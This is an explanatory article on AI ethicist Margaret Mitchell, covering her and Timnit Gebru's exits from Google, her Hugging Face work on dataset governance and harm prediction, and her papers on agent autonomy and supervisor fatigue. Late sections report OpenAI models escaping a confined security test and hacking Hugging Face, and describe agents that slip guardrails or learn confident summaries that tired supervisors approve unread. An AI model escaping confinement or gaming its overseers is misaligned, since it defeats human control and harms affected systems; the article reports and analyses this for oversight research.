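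Mitchell is right that fluent writing is weak evidence of understanding, but the critic is also right that there was much better evidence by 2026, and that it counts against the paper's strongest claim. Most of the paper's practical warnings hold whether or not models understand language. A model that understands its sources can still repeat their prejudices, its abilities don't make its dataset easier to document, and it still can't be held responsible for what it writes.

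### From the retraction demand to the firing

Shortly before Thanksgiving 2020, Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google Research, called Gebru to a video meeting at a few hours' notice. Kacholia told her to retract the paper or remove the names of its Google authors by 27 November. On Thanksgiving Day, Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, read her a list of objections that he was not allowed to send her. By Gebru's account, the unnamed critics complained that the paper treated its subjects "casually" and was too bleak, and claimed that Google had engineered its own language models to avoid the problems. Gebru sent back six pages of answers. Mitchell also tried to save the paper, telling executives that publishing it would help Google argue that it could police itself.

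On 1 December Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future work. Otherwise she would leave after preparing her team. The same day she wrote to an internal mailing list for women, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and telling colleagues to stop writing diversity documents because, she said, they made no difference.

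Kacholia replied on 2 December that Google could not meet the conditions, adding, "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects." She also said parts of the message to the mailing list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Google has called this a resignation ever since, and Gebru calls it a firing. Gebru had said she would leave if Google refused her terms, and MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that she had asked to discuss "a last date" after her holiday. But Google chose the day and cut off her email, so "firing" is the more natural word. By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed a petition against it, according to MIT Technology Review.

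Mitchell, now the team's only leader, at first tried to repair things and drafted an apology for Dean to give. The team unsuccessfully asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reinstate Gebru. Mitchell then used a program to search her work email for evidence of discrimination. By 19 January 2021 Google had locked her account. That day she had publicly criticised Pichai for planning to meet leaders of historically Black colleges while, in her view, the company continued to alienate Black women. In *AWU statement on retaliation against Margaret Mitchell* (2021), her union, the Alphabet Workers Union, called her suspension and Gebru's firing together an attack on people trying to make Google's technology more ethical.

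On 5 February Mitchell published a statement arguing that racism and sexism at Google were at the root of Gebru's firing. Google fired Mitchell on 19 February. She announced it on Twitter with "I'm fired", a minute after writing that Gebru's firing had set off "a domino effect of trauma" and that she believed Google was increasingly punishing the team for it.

### What Mitchell did

In January 2021 Google told Axios that the account had "exfiltrated thousands of files and shared them with multiple external accounts" (*Scoop*, 2021). In February Google said the files included "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees".

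Mitchell said she used automated software to scan emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru, according to Kahn (2021) in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*. Sources inside Google similarly told Simonite that Mitchell wrote a script to retrieve notes she had kept in her work email about incidents she considered discriminatory.

The most specific report that Mitchell copied material, rather than only searching it, comes from an unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg. That person said she was sending her emails with Gebru about discrimination to a personal Google Drive account and to other addresses. Emails about how colleagues behaved would contain colleagues' private information, so Google and Mitchell could be describing some of the same files, which may reconcile much of their accounts. The emails would not obviously explain the "business-sensitive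 documents", and reporters did not establish what those were.

### Whether it broke company rules

Google said its review had confirmed "multiple violations" of its code of conduct and security policies. In its statement to Axios for *Google fires another AI ethics leader*, the company did not identify the rules or the documents.

At the time, Mitchell said much more publicly about Google's motives than about its rules. Her lawyers said in a press release that Google fired her after she raised "concerns of race and gender equity". That could be true even if she had broken a rule.

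Reporters did not settle the question either. If Bloomberg's source is right, a breach is likely, since large companies commonly forbid staff to send internal material to private accounts, whatever the reason. Even then, whether firing her was proportionate depends on what was in the files, and the only published judgement on that comes from Google, the company she was collecting evidence against.

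### Why Google acted

Google cited only the violations as grounds for firing Mitchell and did not mention the paper, but TIME has tied the firing to it. The paper led to the firing indirectly, because it led to Gebru's exit, which led to Mitchell's search, which gave Google its grounds.

In 2022 Mitchell said that misogyny and rivalry over territory had mattered more than the paper's content. She had objected to her treatment since 2018, when she told Dean that colleagues left her out of meetings and email chains and that complaints about her personality had cost her a promotion. Dean doubted that her sex was a factor, but he later let her change supervisors.

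Some evidence supports the rivalry too. In September 2020, 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of language models. Two other teams that worked on responsible AI attended, but nobody had invited the Ethical AI team. Some people told Simonite that those teams, which had closer ties to Google's products, thought the paper intruded on their area of work. Others thought Google was protecting a technology it planned to make money from, and one employee who knew the review process said that research met more resistance the closer it came to search and advertising. Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper, or why.

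All of this bears more directly on Gebru's exit than on Mitchell's. Google said that security software locked Mitchell's account automatically. If so, her criticism of Pichai did not cause the lock. But people decided to fire her, after a month in which she kept criticising the company in public. They may have done so because of the files, the criticism or both, and no published evidence shows which.

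### What changed at Google

The day before it fired Mitchell, Google put Marian Croak in charge of most of its work on responsible AI, including the Ethical AI team. Croak, a Black vice president, had run the engineering group that keeps Google's services working. Gebru had told her about the parrots paper before the dispute, and Croak had said it sounded interesting and asked for a copy.

Bloomberg's *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021) reported that Dean apologised to staff on 19 February for how he had handled Gebru's departure. He promised that Google would grade executives on diversity and double the human resources staff who work on keeping employees. He did not withdraw his criticism of the paper.

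He also changed the review of research so that papers on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers and product teams, and one of his memos gave the legal department a permanent role. Dean told the ethics researchers that when they raised a problem they should also discuss solutions. Google said he meant existing solutions, not ones they would have to invent. The changes made the rules clearer than they had been for Gebru, but also gave more say to lawyers and product teams, who had the most reason to object. One researcher, Nicholas Carlini, had already complained that company lawyers had altered another paper on language models, playing down the problems it reported and removing references to Google's own technology. He compared this to "Big Brother stepping in".

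The conference that had accepted the parrots paper dropped Google as a sponsor, and Luke Stark, a Canadian academic, turned down a $60,000 grant from Google. The company told its critics that it had hundreds of people working on responsible AI and had produced more than 200 publications on the subject in the past year. In May it announced that language models would play a larger part in its search engine.

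The Ethical AI team now had no leaders. Managers told its members that Google would eventually replace Gebru and Mitchell, and Alex Hanna described the team that spring as "in a holding pattern". Bengio, whom the team had come to see as its main ally in management, resigned on 6 April after 14 years at Google and went to Apple.

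## People's rights and human control: Hugging Face and public views since 2021

Hugging Face is a New York company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. It began in 2016 and had 50 or 60 employees when it hired Mitchell in 2021. Bloomberg reported that more than 5,000 organisations, including Google, used the site, and that more than 300 customers paid for extra tools.

Accounts differ on when she started at Hugging Face. Tech Brew's *AI-ethics pioneer Margaret Mitchell on her five-year plan*, an interview from October 2021, gives August. Bloomberg reported that she planned to start in October, and other accounts give November. She probably accepted the job in August and began work in October or November.

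Mitchell had first looked for similar work at other large technology companies. She left Google without severance pay, so she worked as a consultant, partly for startups, which made her more willing to consider a small company. She had also concluded that change from inside a large company depends on its chief executive. Google's incentives may explain this view. In *Oversight of AI* (2024), her written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, she recalled that promotions and raises pushed staff to launch as much as possible, and that nobody was promoted for preventing bad headlines. A research team can't change how a company promotes people, but model cards partly helped with this problem because a team could launch them like a product.

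Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Bloomberg that he wanted ethics to be part of everyone's job rather than the work of a separate team that people consult "once in a while". Mitchell's title, chief ethics scientist, was new. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Coming Age of Agentic AI*, she said the holder should be a computer scientist who also translates human values into what the company does and how it communicates.

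### Measuring a dataset, and getting out of one

Her first task was to build tools that check datasets for bias. Mitchell traces her concern about data to 2015, when she gave an image system at Microsoft photographs of a huge oil depot explosion that had hurt dozens of people. The system generated a comment about how great the scene was, because its training data was full of cheerful remarks.

In her 2024 testimony, Mitchell argued that developers should measure datasets as carefully as they evaluate models. If a dataset contains pictures of children, a model trained on it can probably generate pictures of children. Researchers could establish such links by training a model with and without a certain kind of content, comparing the outputs, and repeating the test as the model gets larger. Developers could then decide what to leave out before training the full model. According to Mitchell,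 this science barely exists, because companies concentrate on collecting as much data as they can. Cost is another likely reason, since each comparison requires at least one more training run.

She also led data governance (who may hold and use data, and with whose consent) for BigScience, a collaboration of universities and other organisations on a language model. She told Tech Brew that she wanted documentation of models and datasets to be normal within a year. Within five years, she hoped to address people's right to contest the use of their words and pictures in training data. She said that, in practice, data belonged to whoever found it rather than to its creator.

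Central repositories are one way to make such a right workable. If a dataset stays in one repository, someone who wants a post removed can ask there instead of having to find every developer's separate copy, and developers who use the repository afterwards get the version without the post.

This does not affect models that have already learned from the post. Mitchell described both finding the data someone objects to and removing its influence from a finished model as unsolved problems. Even finding the data is difficult. A filter can recognise an email address by its @ sign, but a phone number or medical record number looks much like a date or a page number, so a filter that catches them all will also delete a lot of harmless text. A filter built on American definitions may remove US social security numbers but miss other countries' equivalents.

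The five years have now passed. The training-data summaries that the EU and California now require do not let anyone take something out.

### Five groups of people and a grid

In July 2023 Mitchell told Democrats in the House of Representatives that trying to predict every harm from an AI system can feel like catching fish in the sea with bare hands (*Opening Thoughts of Margaret Mitchell*, 2023). On 1 November she gave senators a method for predicting harms at the fourth AI Insight Forum, one of a series of meetings at which they heard from experts. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, closed the forum by saying that biased systems could do real harm, especially to marginalised communities, and that the federal government had to be involved (*Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*, 2023).

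Mitchell's method starts from people instead of technology. She sorts them into five groups:

- people who create data, label it or appear in it
- developers
- deployers, such as a company or government agency that puts a system to work
- users
- people the system affects whether or not they chose it, for instance under surveillance

Developers first identify the groups and subgroups concerned, then work out how the system could help or harm each one in each context, choose measurements that would reveal those effects, and report the results group by group. Like a model card, this process ends in disaggregated evaluation, but it can begin before anyone has built the system.

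The grid pairs people with contexts of use to work out the effects. Users, affected people and contexts can each be intended or unintended. Mitchell expects the most benefit in contexts the developers intended, and the most harm in those they did not. A further row covers uses outside the system's scope, where it won't work, such as asking an image generator for an X-ray of your own arm.

In February 2024 Mitchell applied the grid to Gemini, Google's AI system, in an opinion article for TIME. Users had found that its image generator had trouble producing white people and that it made pictures of racially diverse Nazis. With examples chosen here for illustration, the grid for such a generator might look like this:

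| People | Intended context: illustration | Unintended context: deception or abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | A teacher wants a picture of German soldiers in 1940 | An office worker posts a joke picture as if it were news |
| Unintended users | A child uses a tool meant for adults to illustrate homework | A harasser makes sexual pictures of a singer |
| Affected people the developers planned for | Black doctors appear when someone asks for "a doctor" | Readers believe the joke picture |
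| Affected people they overlooked | An illustrator whose work is in the training data loses a commission | The singer finds the pictures online |

Gemini failed in the first cell. Mitchell thought Google's developers had foreseen that the generator would show too many white people and had probably added a component to show darker skin. But they had not planned for historical scenes, where the same correction makes the picture wrong. She was inferring the design from the pictures, three years after leaving the company, but her explanation fits the errors well.

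The grid's obvious weakness is that someone has to think of the examples. A team that never considers historical scenes will leave them out, and the grid will still look thorough. Mitchell would address this by giving more power to people trained in social science and human-computer interaction, who she believes are better at foresight. That helps less with a chatbot that people use for almost anything. In her testimony, she called "general purpose" a myth, or a way of not being clear about what a system is for. Her criticism of companies is fair, but people do use these systems for purposes nobody listed.

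### Existential risk

Existential risk is the risk that a technology destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. In the 2023 Senate statement, Mitchell placed it under a right to existence, alongside deaths that current systems cause. She therefore counts it as a risk but gives it no special priority.

Her public tone has been more dismissive. In April 2023 TIME placed her in a "third camp", neither utopian nor dystopian, which holds that AI is less powerful than many people claim and that talk of it ending the world helps the companies promoting it, because it makes their products sound powerful. In an interview with Melissa Heikkilä, she called the idea of artificial general intelligence, a system at least as capable as people, "just vibes and snake oil". When TIME asked in September 2023 what kept her up at night, she said it was less the technology than the insular culture of the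 field, which excludes women and people of colour. She said she was more "infuriated" than worried.

In her 2024 testimony, Mitchell wrote that people disagree about whether to put present harms or existential risk first, but that "the solutions are largely the same". She argued that a model is most likely to activate weapons and deny having done so when its training data contains something similar. Developers who measure their data and test models in small steps could therefore predict both discrimination and catastrophe.

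Malo Bourgon gave senators the opposite view at a later forum in the same series. He heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned mainly with human extinction. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), he argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general systems, and that the approach of the last fifty years would not work on them. Researchers who share this view can reasonably reply to Mitchell that a system that learns by trial and error can reach a goal in ways nobody wrote down, so its training data may give no warning. Testing in small steps may also fail if a system behaves well until it is strong enough to do otherwise.

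The point about corporate interests doesn't answer this, because companies can profit from a warning that is also true, and Bourgon's institute has no AI model to sell. Mitchell is right that better testing and documentation would help with both kinds of harm. But "largely the same" is true only of dangers that show up in the data, and she acknowledges in her testimony that researchers disagree about whether models can produce things with no counterpart in that data.

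She also told TIME that she was not sure open models, which anyone can download and which are central to Hugging Face's business, lead to more harm overall. Malicious people use closed systems too, and they need another service, such as a social network, to spread what they make. Safeguards on that service can stop them. This works for fake pictures, but less well for software that breaks into computers, because it can do harm without an audience.

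### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell's most direct proposal about dangerous AI concerns agents, AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues from the premises that autonomy comes in levels and that risk to people grows as they cede control.

They distinguish five levels:

| Level | What the system decides | What people decide |
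|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does | Everything |
| Router | When to take each path | How each path works |
| Tool call | How to run a function | Which functions the program runs |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when and how | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, including new code that it writes and runs | Nothing |

They oppose letting agents write their own code because such agents can create breaches that developers did not foresee. Up to the fourth level, developers choose the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders.

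But whether an agent writes code is a poor measure of how much control people have over it. Programmers now routinely use agents that write and run code inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer. Hugging Face offers a toolkit for building such agents, smolagents, and in All Tech Is Human's *This Month in Responsible AI with Margaret Mitchell*, Mitchell praised its sandbox and its advice on keeping human oversight. A sandboxed agent is fully autonomous according to the paper's table, but not under its other definition, which requires an agent to run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". Meanwhile, a fourth-level agent with access to a bank account could empty it without writing any code. The levels are therefore only a rough guide to what matters, which is how much an agent can do and whether anyone can stop it.

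To support the claim about risk, Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from marketing, industry surveys, news and research. They sorted these under 14 values, such as privacy, safety and efficiency, and examined how greater autonomy affects each. Some effects were mixed. A more autonomous agent can be more helpful but also more likely to replace someone's job. For privacy, safety and security, they found that risk only rises. Errors also build up. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and nobody corrects it, it will finish a 100-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

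This is a careful catalogue of what could go wrong, but it doesn't measure how often those things happen. Risk also doesn't always rise with autonomy. When a driverless car has a fraction of a second to avoid a collision, handing control to a distracted passenger would increase the risk. Human control reduces risk when the human is better placed to decide, which varies by task.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers should keep agents semi-autonomous. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. They find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, which is hard to reconcile with their own analysis that helpfulness and possibly efficiency keep rising with autonomy. They also leave out what customers want. The business professor Ethan Mollick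 wrote in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, in August 2026 that AI companies want agents that run for a long time and solve problems without human intervention. A convincing case for giving up full autonomy would have to weigh the lost benefits against the harms, and a list of values isn't enough for that. The case against full autonomy is much stronger for weapons than for booking software.

### When the supervisor stops paying attention

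A year and a half later, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argued in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents wears down the abilities people need to supervise them.

They build on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge on the "irony of automation". The more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when something goes wrong. With agents, the trouble starts when a user has approved so many harmless requests for permission that they stop reading them. Experienced programmers take an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. If the developer then trains the next version to treat approvals as a sign of success, the system learns to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which tired people approve even faster.

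Their remedies include having supervisors write down their own decision before they see the agent's, planting known errors to check whether anyone notices, and making people regularly do the job without AI. They also say that the person who approves an action should not profit from it. They admit that tracking supervisors' attention is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems designed to make them think.

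Mitchell and colleagues expect three objections. The first is that users will adapt, as they did to search engines. The researchers answer that a search engine returns a document to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act. The second is that better explanations of what agents do will solve the problem. The researchers agree that explanations help, but say that tired people don't read them closely either. The third is that well-aligned agents will need no supervision. The researchers reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training on human approval can't produce them if the humans approve carelessly.

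The evidence for this is suggestive, since the paper presents no new experiment and draws much of its evidence from chatbots, older kinds of automation and programmers' own reports. If the argument is right, it undermines Mitchell's 2025 recommendation of semi-autonomous agents. An agent whose supervisor approves everything is effectively autonomous, and it is more dangerous because it appears to be supervised. The research institute Data & Society (2026) announced her as a speaker at an August panel on the same problem.

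On 21 July 2026 OpenAI said that two of its most capable models had escaped from a closed environment during a security test, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer. Cameron (2026) describes the escape in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* adds that Hugging Face had reported an intrusion the week before and suspected an AI agent.

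Commentators disagreed about whom or what to blame. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, objected that words like "rogue" distract from managers' decisions and could hinder the investigations by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* accepted that the model was in a sense doing what OpenAI had told it to do, but argued that playing this down as anything other than a misaligned AI misses the point. Platformer argued that OpenAI was responsible and also did not fully control its models, which seems right.

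Mitchell does not appear to have commented publicly on the attack, which supports parts of her earlier work and challenges others. She has long blamed the culture of AI companies and their misleading vocabulary, as Nguyen and colleagues do. The 2025 paper also warned that an agent might find a way around its guardrails. But OpenAI had confined these agents, so they were not meant to be fully autonomous, and they still escaped. An agent's intended level of autonomy is a poor guide to human control unless its limits hold. The attack also counts against the "third camp" view that AI is less powerful than people claim.

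### Recognition

TIME named Mitchell to the TIME 100, its general list of influential people, in April 2023 and to its first TIME100 AI list that September. With its September interview with her, the magazine disclosed that Salesforce, whose chief executive Marc Benioff co-owns TIME, had invested in Hugging Face. Fortune has also included her among its top innovators.

In 2026 Mitchell was a keynote speaker at RecSys, a conference on recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos or products to show each person. In the abstract of her talk, *Curating Minds*, she treats the design of these systems as a series of ethical choices. A system that gives people more of what they like can also polarise them, and people with money or connections can reach users first. She proposed to show how designers with other priorities could build systems that widen what people know without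 making their views more alike.
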